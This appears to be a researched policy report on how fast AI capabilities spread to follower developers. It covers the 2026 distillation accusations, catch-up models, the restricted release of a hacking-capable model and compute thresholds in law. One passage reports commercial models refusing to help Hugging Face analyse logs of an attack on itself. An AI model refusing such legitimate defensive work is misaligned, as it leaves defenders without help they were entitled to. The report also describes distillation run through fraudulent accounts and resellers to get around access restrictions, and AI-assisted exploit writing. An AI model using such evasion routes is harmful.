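Followers can copy methods most easily when someone has published them. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and build on one another's work, which Lambert considers an advantage over Silicon Valley, where people share technical secrets in chats with friends. In March 2026, for example, Moonshot published a report on a new way of passing information between a model's layers, and four months later it used the method in Kimi K3. American companies can read these reports too, so publication doesn't help only the followers.

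Followers can sometimes catch up just by knowing that something can be done. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a similar protein model within seven months, knowing little more than the broad outline of the design. The team's model scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the training compute. Reasoning models spread in the same way. Several developers released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less compute. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company moves ahead with a new kind of training and the others then work out what it did.

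A follower that knows exactly what to do still has to train the model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months. With a lag of four to six months, that leaves one to three months to learn the method and prepare the data. Followers are probably often working on the same ideas before the closed model comes out.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but others have moved the opposite way. The leaders also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves may therefore help the leaders more than the followers.

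Followers also make discoveries of their own. Moonshot says that changes to the model's design made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they also do a lot of original research, since they wouldn't need to run so many experiments if they could copy everything.

### Making up for a tenth of the compute

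In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up. A method that makes everyone twice as efficient leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so followers can only narrow it through advantages that help them more than they help leaders.

Ho doubts that the followers' own research gives them such an advantage. Having little compute pushes them to use it efficiently and try risky ideas, but testing ideas also takes compute, and some methods work best in very large training runs. Copying also has limited benefit, because leaders learn from followers too. In one economic study, a 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2 to 3%, which doesn't suggest an effect large enough to offset a tenfold difference.

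Distillation is more promising, because it lets a follower benefit from a model that someone else paid to train. Ho tentatively guesses that it lets followers match broad capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Overall, Ho concludes that followers probably can't compete at the frontier without more compute.

Followers can be only months behind despite having less compute because they have to match an older model, not the newest one. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about a year behind. The measured lag is even shorter, perhaps because the leaders also use their budgets to serve customers and run experiments, so their best models may not take ten times as much training compute as the followers' best.

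### The distillation accusations of 2026

In the strict sense, distillation trains a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next word. Closed models' services don't provide all of these probabilities, so followers have to train on the closed model's written answers instead. They can also use the closed model to create practice tasks or grade their own models' work.

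Developers routinely distill their own models, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said that others had distilled their models, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reported.

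The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic traced some of the traffic to Moonshot by matching technical data to the public profiles of senior staff there. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

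The US government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios acknowledged that the resulting copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. In July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

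Moonshot had already denied rumours about Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who heads its enterprise business, attributed the improvement to original changes to the model's design (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot for releasing the weights, conceded that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance.

After Kratsios's accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave 1 July as Fable 5's public release date and 15 July as K3's launch date, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, however, and K3 launched on 16 July, 37 days later. Either interval is too short to train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch but may be long enough to add Fable's answers in the last stage of training, so the dates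 don't settle whether the accusation is true.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling frontier AI models. The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, but gave no direct evidence that the government had directed the campaigns, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out.

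China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said distillation was common practice, including among American companies, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies provided no evidence.

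Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Still, its account is specific enough that large-scale distillation very likely happened. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, has less support. According to SecureWorld's summary, the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to the training of V3 and R1. But most of the models they listed as targets, including Claude 3.7, came out after the original V3 and R1, so those models' outputs could only have gone into later versions.

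### How much does distillation shorten the lag?

Lambert's Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic, estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is much more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers that Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 model. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have had a negligible effect.

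Distillation can work well even with relatively little data. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 34%. Distilled models may also do better on targeted benchmarks than in general use.

The main reason to expect imitating other models to help followers less at the frontier is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The model learns mainly from its own attempts, so a follower can't replace them with another model's answers. Producing these attempts takes most of the compute. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* adds that imitation works badly on long tasks.

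A distilled model that makes a mistake halfway through a task may never have seen an example of how to recover. Its benchmark scores can still rise, which is one reason *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats the value of distillation as an open question.

Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, and distilled examples are a cheap way to train one to that point. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that followers could do without them. DeepSeek showed this in 2025 by training a version of R1 without such examples, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write examples, as American companies do, but generating them with a model is much cheaper.

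Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves followers. If it cuts the compute a follower needs threefold, and other progress cuts it three- to sixfold a year, distillation saves 7 to 12 months. That estimate is probably too high for frontier models, because the evidence for large savings comes mostly from small models that learned largely by imitation. Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to the later stages of the Chinese companies' training.

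Open-weight models are about as far behind the frontier in hacking as in general ability. If distillation were the main reason followers keep up, they should be much further behind in hacking, because Anthropic's filters make that ability hard to distil, as The Decoder pointed out in the case of Kimi K3. This is only a rough check, because some hacking skill comes with general programming ability, which followers can distil. But it suggests that ending distillation would lengthen the lag by some months without stopping followers from catching up.

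### A model of catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a simple way to consider all these routes together. Gan, an economist, wanted to know how long a country that pauses AI development would stay ahead of one that continues.

In the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. Diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. (This δ has nothing to do with the task difficulty in item response theory.) If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

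T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Diffusion's share of the follower's progress at that moment is u / (1 + u).

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader. It would close the gap in six months if it could maintain that speed after the leader stopped. But as the gap shrinks, there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower slows down. The catch-up time exceeds the original lead by a factor of

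T / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If catching up takes twelve months, this factor is 2, which gives u ≈ 3.9. About 80% (3.9 / 4.9) of the follower's initial progress then comes from diffusion, and δ is about 13% a month. The table shows the gap in months of progress at the follower's original speed.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's speed | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
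| 0 | 6.0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

Over the whole year, diffusion closes about 60% of the gap and the follower's own research closes the other 40%.

Gan inferred the 80% figure rather than measuring it. Gan took a catch-up time of twelve months and a lead of four to eight months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the share of diffusion that would make them consistent. That share is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for six months and 58% for eight months. A more detailed version of the model, in which AI speeds up research, gives 81% but depends on the same assumed catch-up time.

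You can't work out the share from a measured lag alone. A follower with as much compute as the leader could be six months behind only because it started later. In Gan's detailed model, such a follower catches up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader. The twelve-month figure applies only if the leader stops. If the leader keeps advancing and the follower keeps pace, the follower reaches today's frontier in six months, because the leader's new work gives it more to learn from.

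In the detailed model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If distillation accounted for half of all diffusion, ending it would therefore add about three months, because the other half would continue through published methods, staff moves and the knowledge that something is possible. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months.

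### Unequal compute and chip controls

Unequal compute is the most likely cause of a longer lag. Ho tentatively thinks the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hasn't either. But American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Ho thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said it may be widening.

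A growing compute gap wouldn't necessarily slow the spread of older capabilities. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while reaching an earlier, "good enough" level costs about $5 million. The ratio between the two costs grows from about 40 today to several thousand. The $5 million figure depends on followers being able to build on new open-weight models, so somebody still has to pay to train those models and then give them away.

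Benchmarks might not show a widening gap either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which models trained on a constant budget eventually approach the frontier's scores, even though the frontier's budget grows exponentially. This happens because a score can't exceed 100%. Suppose the leader's score rises from 98.2% to 99.995% while the follower's rises from 88% to 99.75%. The difference falls from 10 points to a quarter of a point, but the leader's odds of success rise from about 7 to about 50 times the follower's. Even so, the follower may have reached the level at which a particular ability becomes dangerous.

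American export controls aim to keep the compute gap wide. Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services, and China may eventually make enough good chips itself. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If so, Moonshot's Kimi K3 isn't good evidence of what a follower can do without such chips.

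Anthropic argues that distillation makes controls on chip sales look less effective than they are, because people mistake copied abilities for Chinese efficiency, and that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but Lambert, who works on open models, also expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation. Access to a closed model partly makes up for a follower's lack of chips, and blocking that access across thousands of accounts seems almost impossible.

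A leading company can prevent followers from training on its best model's outputs by not releasing that model to the public. But Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling API access, because its customers depend on it.

### Will followers keep publishing weights?

The lag for open-weight models would also grow if followers kept their best models closed. Publishing weights attracts users and lets other companies run the model, which helps a developer short of chips. Two days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had to suspend new consumer subscriptions because demand had nearly reached its servers' capacity. But anyone can then sell access to a published model and undercut its developer, which matters more as training becomes more expensive.

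Since mid-2024, Alibaba has published most of its models but kept the best ones closed. Moonshot intends to keep publishing its models and core methods, according to 快科技's *K3火了之后Kimi回应质疑* (2026), while charging higher prices for its own service.

The Chinese government could also change the followers' plans. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, so it wouldn't ban publishing weights. But a licence requirement could delay a release and would let officials stop one. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

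If Chinese developers stopped releasing open weights, American models could partly replace theirs. Amazon's Ergo is only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and American developers can legally buy the best chips. The lag could become much shorter if an American developer with a frontier-sized budget published its best model, but Ergo and Reflection AI's Beam haven't brought open weights closer to the frontier than Chinese models have.

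### AI that helps with research

AI could help followers make up for a shortage of experienced researchers, and followers can either rent closed models or run open-weight ones. But the leaders get the best models first and have more chips to run them on. In April, Ho judged that this advantage was noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years. It could then widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

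The capability gap could widen even if the lag in months stays the same. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing the best human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up, so the first half of that improvement takes about 15 months and the second half about three. When the leader reaches the end, a follower still six months behind is not yet halfway.

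## How long does restricting access to a model delay others?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far of a developer holding back a model because of its hacking ability. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give the model only to selected defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. The first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. At the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is about as good at writing exploits. If Z.ai kept to its planned date of 28 August, the defenders had 143 days between the announcement and that release.

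Selected access accounts for less than half of that time. After 63 days of it, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, to the public. From then on, the main obstacles for attackers were Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic's control of the weights.

### What defenders fixed in 143 days

About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered 400 of them serious.

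Patching was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 flaws it believed were serious, and the maintainers had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that some projects fix flaws without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release.

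*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger at the end of the summer, nearly five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Anthropic had 26,153 findings but had still reported fewer than a tenth of them to maintainers, because people had to check each one first. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. Many findings were also less serious than they first seemed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, compared with only 51.3% for the maintainers.

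The ledger also listed 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported but nobody had confirmed as fixed. Clearing them would take about two years at a rate of 421 fixes every five months, or more than four years at a rate of 202. At those rates, an extra month of restricted access would have added only about 40 to 80 open-source fixes. Having more people to check reports and write fixes would probably have helped more than extra time.

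Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model they could already buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This weakens the case that defenders needed exclusive access to Mythos Preview, though Opus 4.7 is less capable and presumably missed some of the hardest flaws.

### What happened after GLM-5.3

In an assessment on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, but that defenders could benefit from the model too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Glasswing gave defenders a useful head start. GLM-5.3 was most clearly similar to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and was probably weaker at carrying out complete attacks.

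*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reported that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Later that month, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began calling it "Black October", according to Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert also mentions reports that incident responders were under strain and that hackers may have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. But disclosing a flaw is different from attacking someone with it, and Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies were frequent victims long before these models existed.

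On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

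This is good evidence that attackers use open models. It doesn't show how much of the rise depended on them, since some attackers used resold access instead. It also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 in particular caused the rise. The rise began within weeks of the model's release, but closed models had improved over the same period, and attackers had had more time to build tools around older open models.

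The best evidence about GLM-5.3 itself comes from Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The experiment tested the patch gap, the time between a project publishing a fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 built each attack within 48 hours, the fastest in 12. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which is still too slow if an attacker needs only two days.

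The patch gap complicates the case for Glasswing because each published fix protects people who update but briefly increases the danger for everyone else. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. They also found limits to the model's abilities. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, and the attacks on the newest Firefox versions needed another, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

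### Why a temporary delay can help

The usual theory of how AI abilities spread comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They describe two effects of better hardware and methods. More people can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get more performance from a given budget (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore keep finding new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

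This lets the leaders know early what others will soon be able to do. They can warn governments and use their better models to build defences, such as tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues see several ways this could fail. A leader that doesn't test its model carefully may not notice a dangerous ability until the public has access. The lead also shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling, although a leader could still run many more copies of its model than an attacker can. And in some fields a better model may not help. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

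The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues that a government can keep watching the few developers at the frontier, because they always need enormous computing power. But preventing misuse means controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and the computing power needed for that keeps falling. Restricting it permanently would eventually require monitoring ordinary computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear controls, which have a physical bottleneck to guard, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

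Toner still supports holding back dangerous models for a while, provided society uses the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because limiting its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows. Toner also suggests gaining time without restricting anyone, by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Starting work six months before a capability appears gives defenders as much extra time as lengthening the open-weight lag by six months.

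Toner doesn't promise this will be enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case the lag would give no warning.

### Calculating the preparation window

To see whether the preparation window is long enough, it helps to start with the capability lag, add the time attackers need to start using the open-weight model, and subtract the time defenders need. The result is the effective preparation window:

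W = L + A − D

L is the capability lag, measured forward from the restricted model. A is the adoption time, from the release of the open weights to the first serious attacks. D is the time defenders need to put a protection in place, including getting it to users. If W is positive, the protection is ready before the attacks begin. If W is negative, people are exposed to attacks for that length of time before the protection is ready.

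The lag L is about 20 weeks for writing exploits, judging by Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Nobody has measured A, the time an attacker needs. Ament and colleagues needed under two days for each attack, but only after building a realistic test environment, and they spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox. The table assumes that A is four weeks for hacking. For biology, it assumes that L is 8 months, slightly more than the shortest lag that fits the tests of rare expert knowledge. It also assumes that an attacker would need 12 months to obtain equipment and learn the laboratory work. These assumed values are illustrative guesses, as are most of the defence times.

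| Defence | Lag (L) | Adoption (A) | Time needed (D) | Effective window (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from a well-staffed company | 20 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Patch from a slow volunteer project | 20 weeks | 4 weeks | 19 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Stockpile of masks and other protective equipment | 8 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| New vaccine | 8 months | 12 months | 60 months | −40 months |

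The 19 weeks for a volunteer project come from the software industry's usual rules for disclosing flaws. People who find a flaw normally keep it secret for 90 days or, if it is fixed sooner, until about 45 days after the fix. If the maintainers take the full 90 days to fix it and users take another 45 to update, the whole process takes 135 days, or about 19 weeks. To finish before attacks begin, the project must learn of the flaw within its effective window, the first five weeks after the restricted model appears. Even a well-staffed company has only 18 weeks to find its flaws.

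The length of the lag therefore makes a large difference for patching. If the lag were two months instead of five, the slow project would be exposed for weeks even if it heard about the flaw on the first day.

Even if the lag doubled to 16 months, developing a new vaccine would take 32 months longer than that. The first COVID-19 vaccines took only about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, but their developers drew on years of research into related viruses, and producing and distributing enough doses took much longer. Vaccine makers also can't begin until they know which virus to target, and an attacker won't reveal that in advance. For biological threats, a short lag is better used to prepare measures that work against many diseases. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and screening orders for synthetic DNA.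 Toner also thought it was already clear that models would soon help novices create known pathogens, so this work could begin without waiting for proof of the danger.

### Different attackers face different delays

The calculation assumes that all attackers have to wait for the open-weight release, but some don't. A government might steal the restricted model or train its own. A criminal group might buy access through a reseller. But someone without money or contacts may have to wait even longer than the lag, because the best open-weight models don't fit on a home computer.

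*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes mathematically how long restricting a model delays different groups. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate λ (lambda), so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). In the paper's illustrative example, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so the restriction would delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

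Restricting access can still be worthwhile because it most delays opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute. Nearly all of them would still be without one after a year. Whether that delay justifies the burden on defenders depends on how much damage these attackers would do. Similarly, safeguards on an open-weight model can be useful against casual users even if skilled users can remove them.

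Commey also calculates the chance that a head start for selected defenders succeeds, meaning that they finish a protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the selected defenders finish their work, λ is the attackers' rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The table uses Commey's value of 0.95 for λ and compares the 143 days before GLM-5.3 with a head start that never ends.

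| Average time to finish the protection | Chance of success with 143 days | Chance with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 96% | 96% |
| 5 months | 52% | 72% |
| 2 years | 15% | 34% |
| 5 years | 6% | 17% |

Even an unlimited restriction fails two times in three when the defence takes two years, because attackers often find another way in before the defence is ready. The estimated chances of success for slow defences are probably too high, because the formula assumes that work that takes five years on average could finish in the first few months, which isn't true of a vaccine.

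Speeding up the work helps more than extending the restriction. For a protection that takes five months on average, removing the time limit raises the chance of success from 52% to 72%, while finishing the work in two weeks raises it to 96%. Axios reported that Z.ai also gave selected security partners a head start with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this lasted two weeks, and that the company then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Under the formula, two weeks has a 9% chance of being long enough to finish a protection that takes five months on average.

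Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders followed by open release in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and open release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. Wider ranges raised the share for permanent restriction to 32%. The model is mostly useful for identifying which facts matter. Many of these are unknown, including how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

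### Does restriction mainly hurt defenders?

The best example of restrictions hindering a defender is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models. According to Commey, the company's security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a tested open model ready for such cases, but it didn't conclude that closed models should drop their safeguards.

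Restrictions can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their intentions. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June the US government limited Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. A hospital abroad could then use the Chinese model but not the stronger American ones, and anyone who wanted to attack the hospital could use the Chinese model too.

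Open models also help defenders find flaws. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. But as Glasswing showed, finding flaws only protects people once someone fixes them.

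Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks Delangue's argument is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. This is the strongest reason to restrict a model for a time. Releasing it to everyone at once favours whoever can use it first, and organisations with old equipment and few technical staff will usually be last.

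Those organisations gain from restriction only if someone else's fixes reach them, such as a software company's automatic updates. If they don't install updates, a longer restriction mostly postpones the problem. An article in Lawfare concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models from bad actors and should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. The British centre's November findings support the call for better basic security, but they don't show that delay is useless, since fixing old systems takes time too.

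Restricting only the best model may also leave much of the danger in place. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, and that they could gain more from a private model that helps with many steps of an attack than from one that excels at finding rare flaws. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit this account better than they fit fears of a flood of entirely new exploits.

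### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

In early October 2026, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. Lambert thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but that these would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new level of danger. The main evidence Lambert gave was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview.

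Lambert revisited the argument on 30 October, after the wave of critical flaws, and still mostly stood by it but was nervous about it. Lambert doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe. Lambert also pointed out that even the Firefox attack requires both an exploit and a way to get people to visit a malicious website.

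GLM-5.3's mild effects in its first month are weak evidence about what a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla and other large companies had spent months fixing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before that work was done. One month is also a short test, because criminals need time to build a new model into their methods. But a leak would have given the model to every defender as well, including those outside Glasswing.

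A better test would compare the flaws that attackers used in autumn 2026 with the flaws that Glasswing's partners had already fixed. The restriction prevented real damage if attackers often tried flaws that the partners had closed in time, but it made little difference to those attacks if attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords and years-old flaws. The British centre's statement that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks suggests that the restriction made little difference to ordinary crime. It is weaker evidence about skilled attackers who look for new flaws, the group Anthropic was most worried about.

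## How long does a compute threshold stay useful?

A compute threshold can identify the developers of the largest AI models for years, but it can stop covering a particular dangerous capability within months. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the first model with that capability took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a developer can train a model with the same capability below the threshold after about eight months. At the more cautious rate of threefold a year, this becomes possible after about a year and a half.

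### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (indicative) | Enforceable since August 2026 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
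| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ | Took effect in January 2026 | Public reports on new models and incident reports; large companies must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests |

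Under European Commission guidelines, which aren't legally binding, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this amount of compute corresponds to a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced ones. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the lighter duties, but not from the ones for systemic risk.

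Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

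California's law counts compute from later fine-tuning as well as from the original training run toward its threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The American executive order mostly required developers to report what they were doing, and President Trump revoked it, as Özcan and colleagues note. Heim and Koessler (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024) doubted that the order's lower threshold for biological models made sense, because many groups can afford to train specialised biological models, and data quality matters more than compute to what those models can do.

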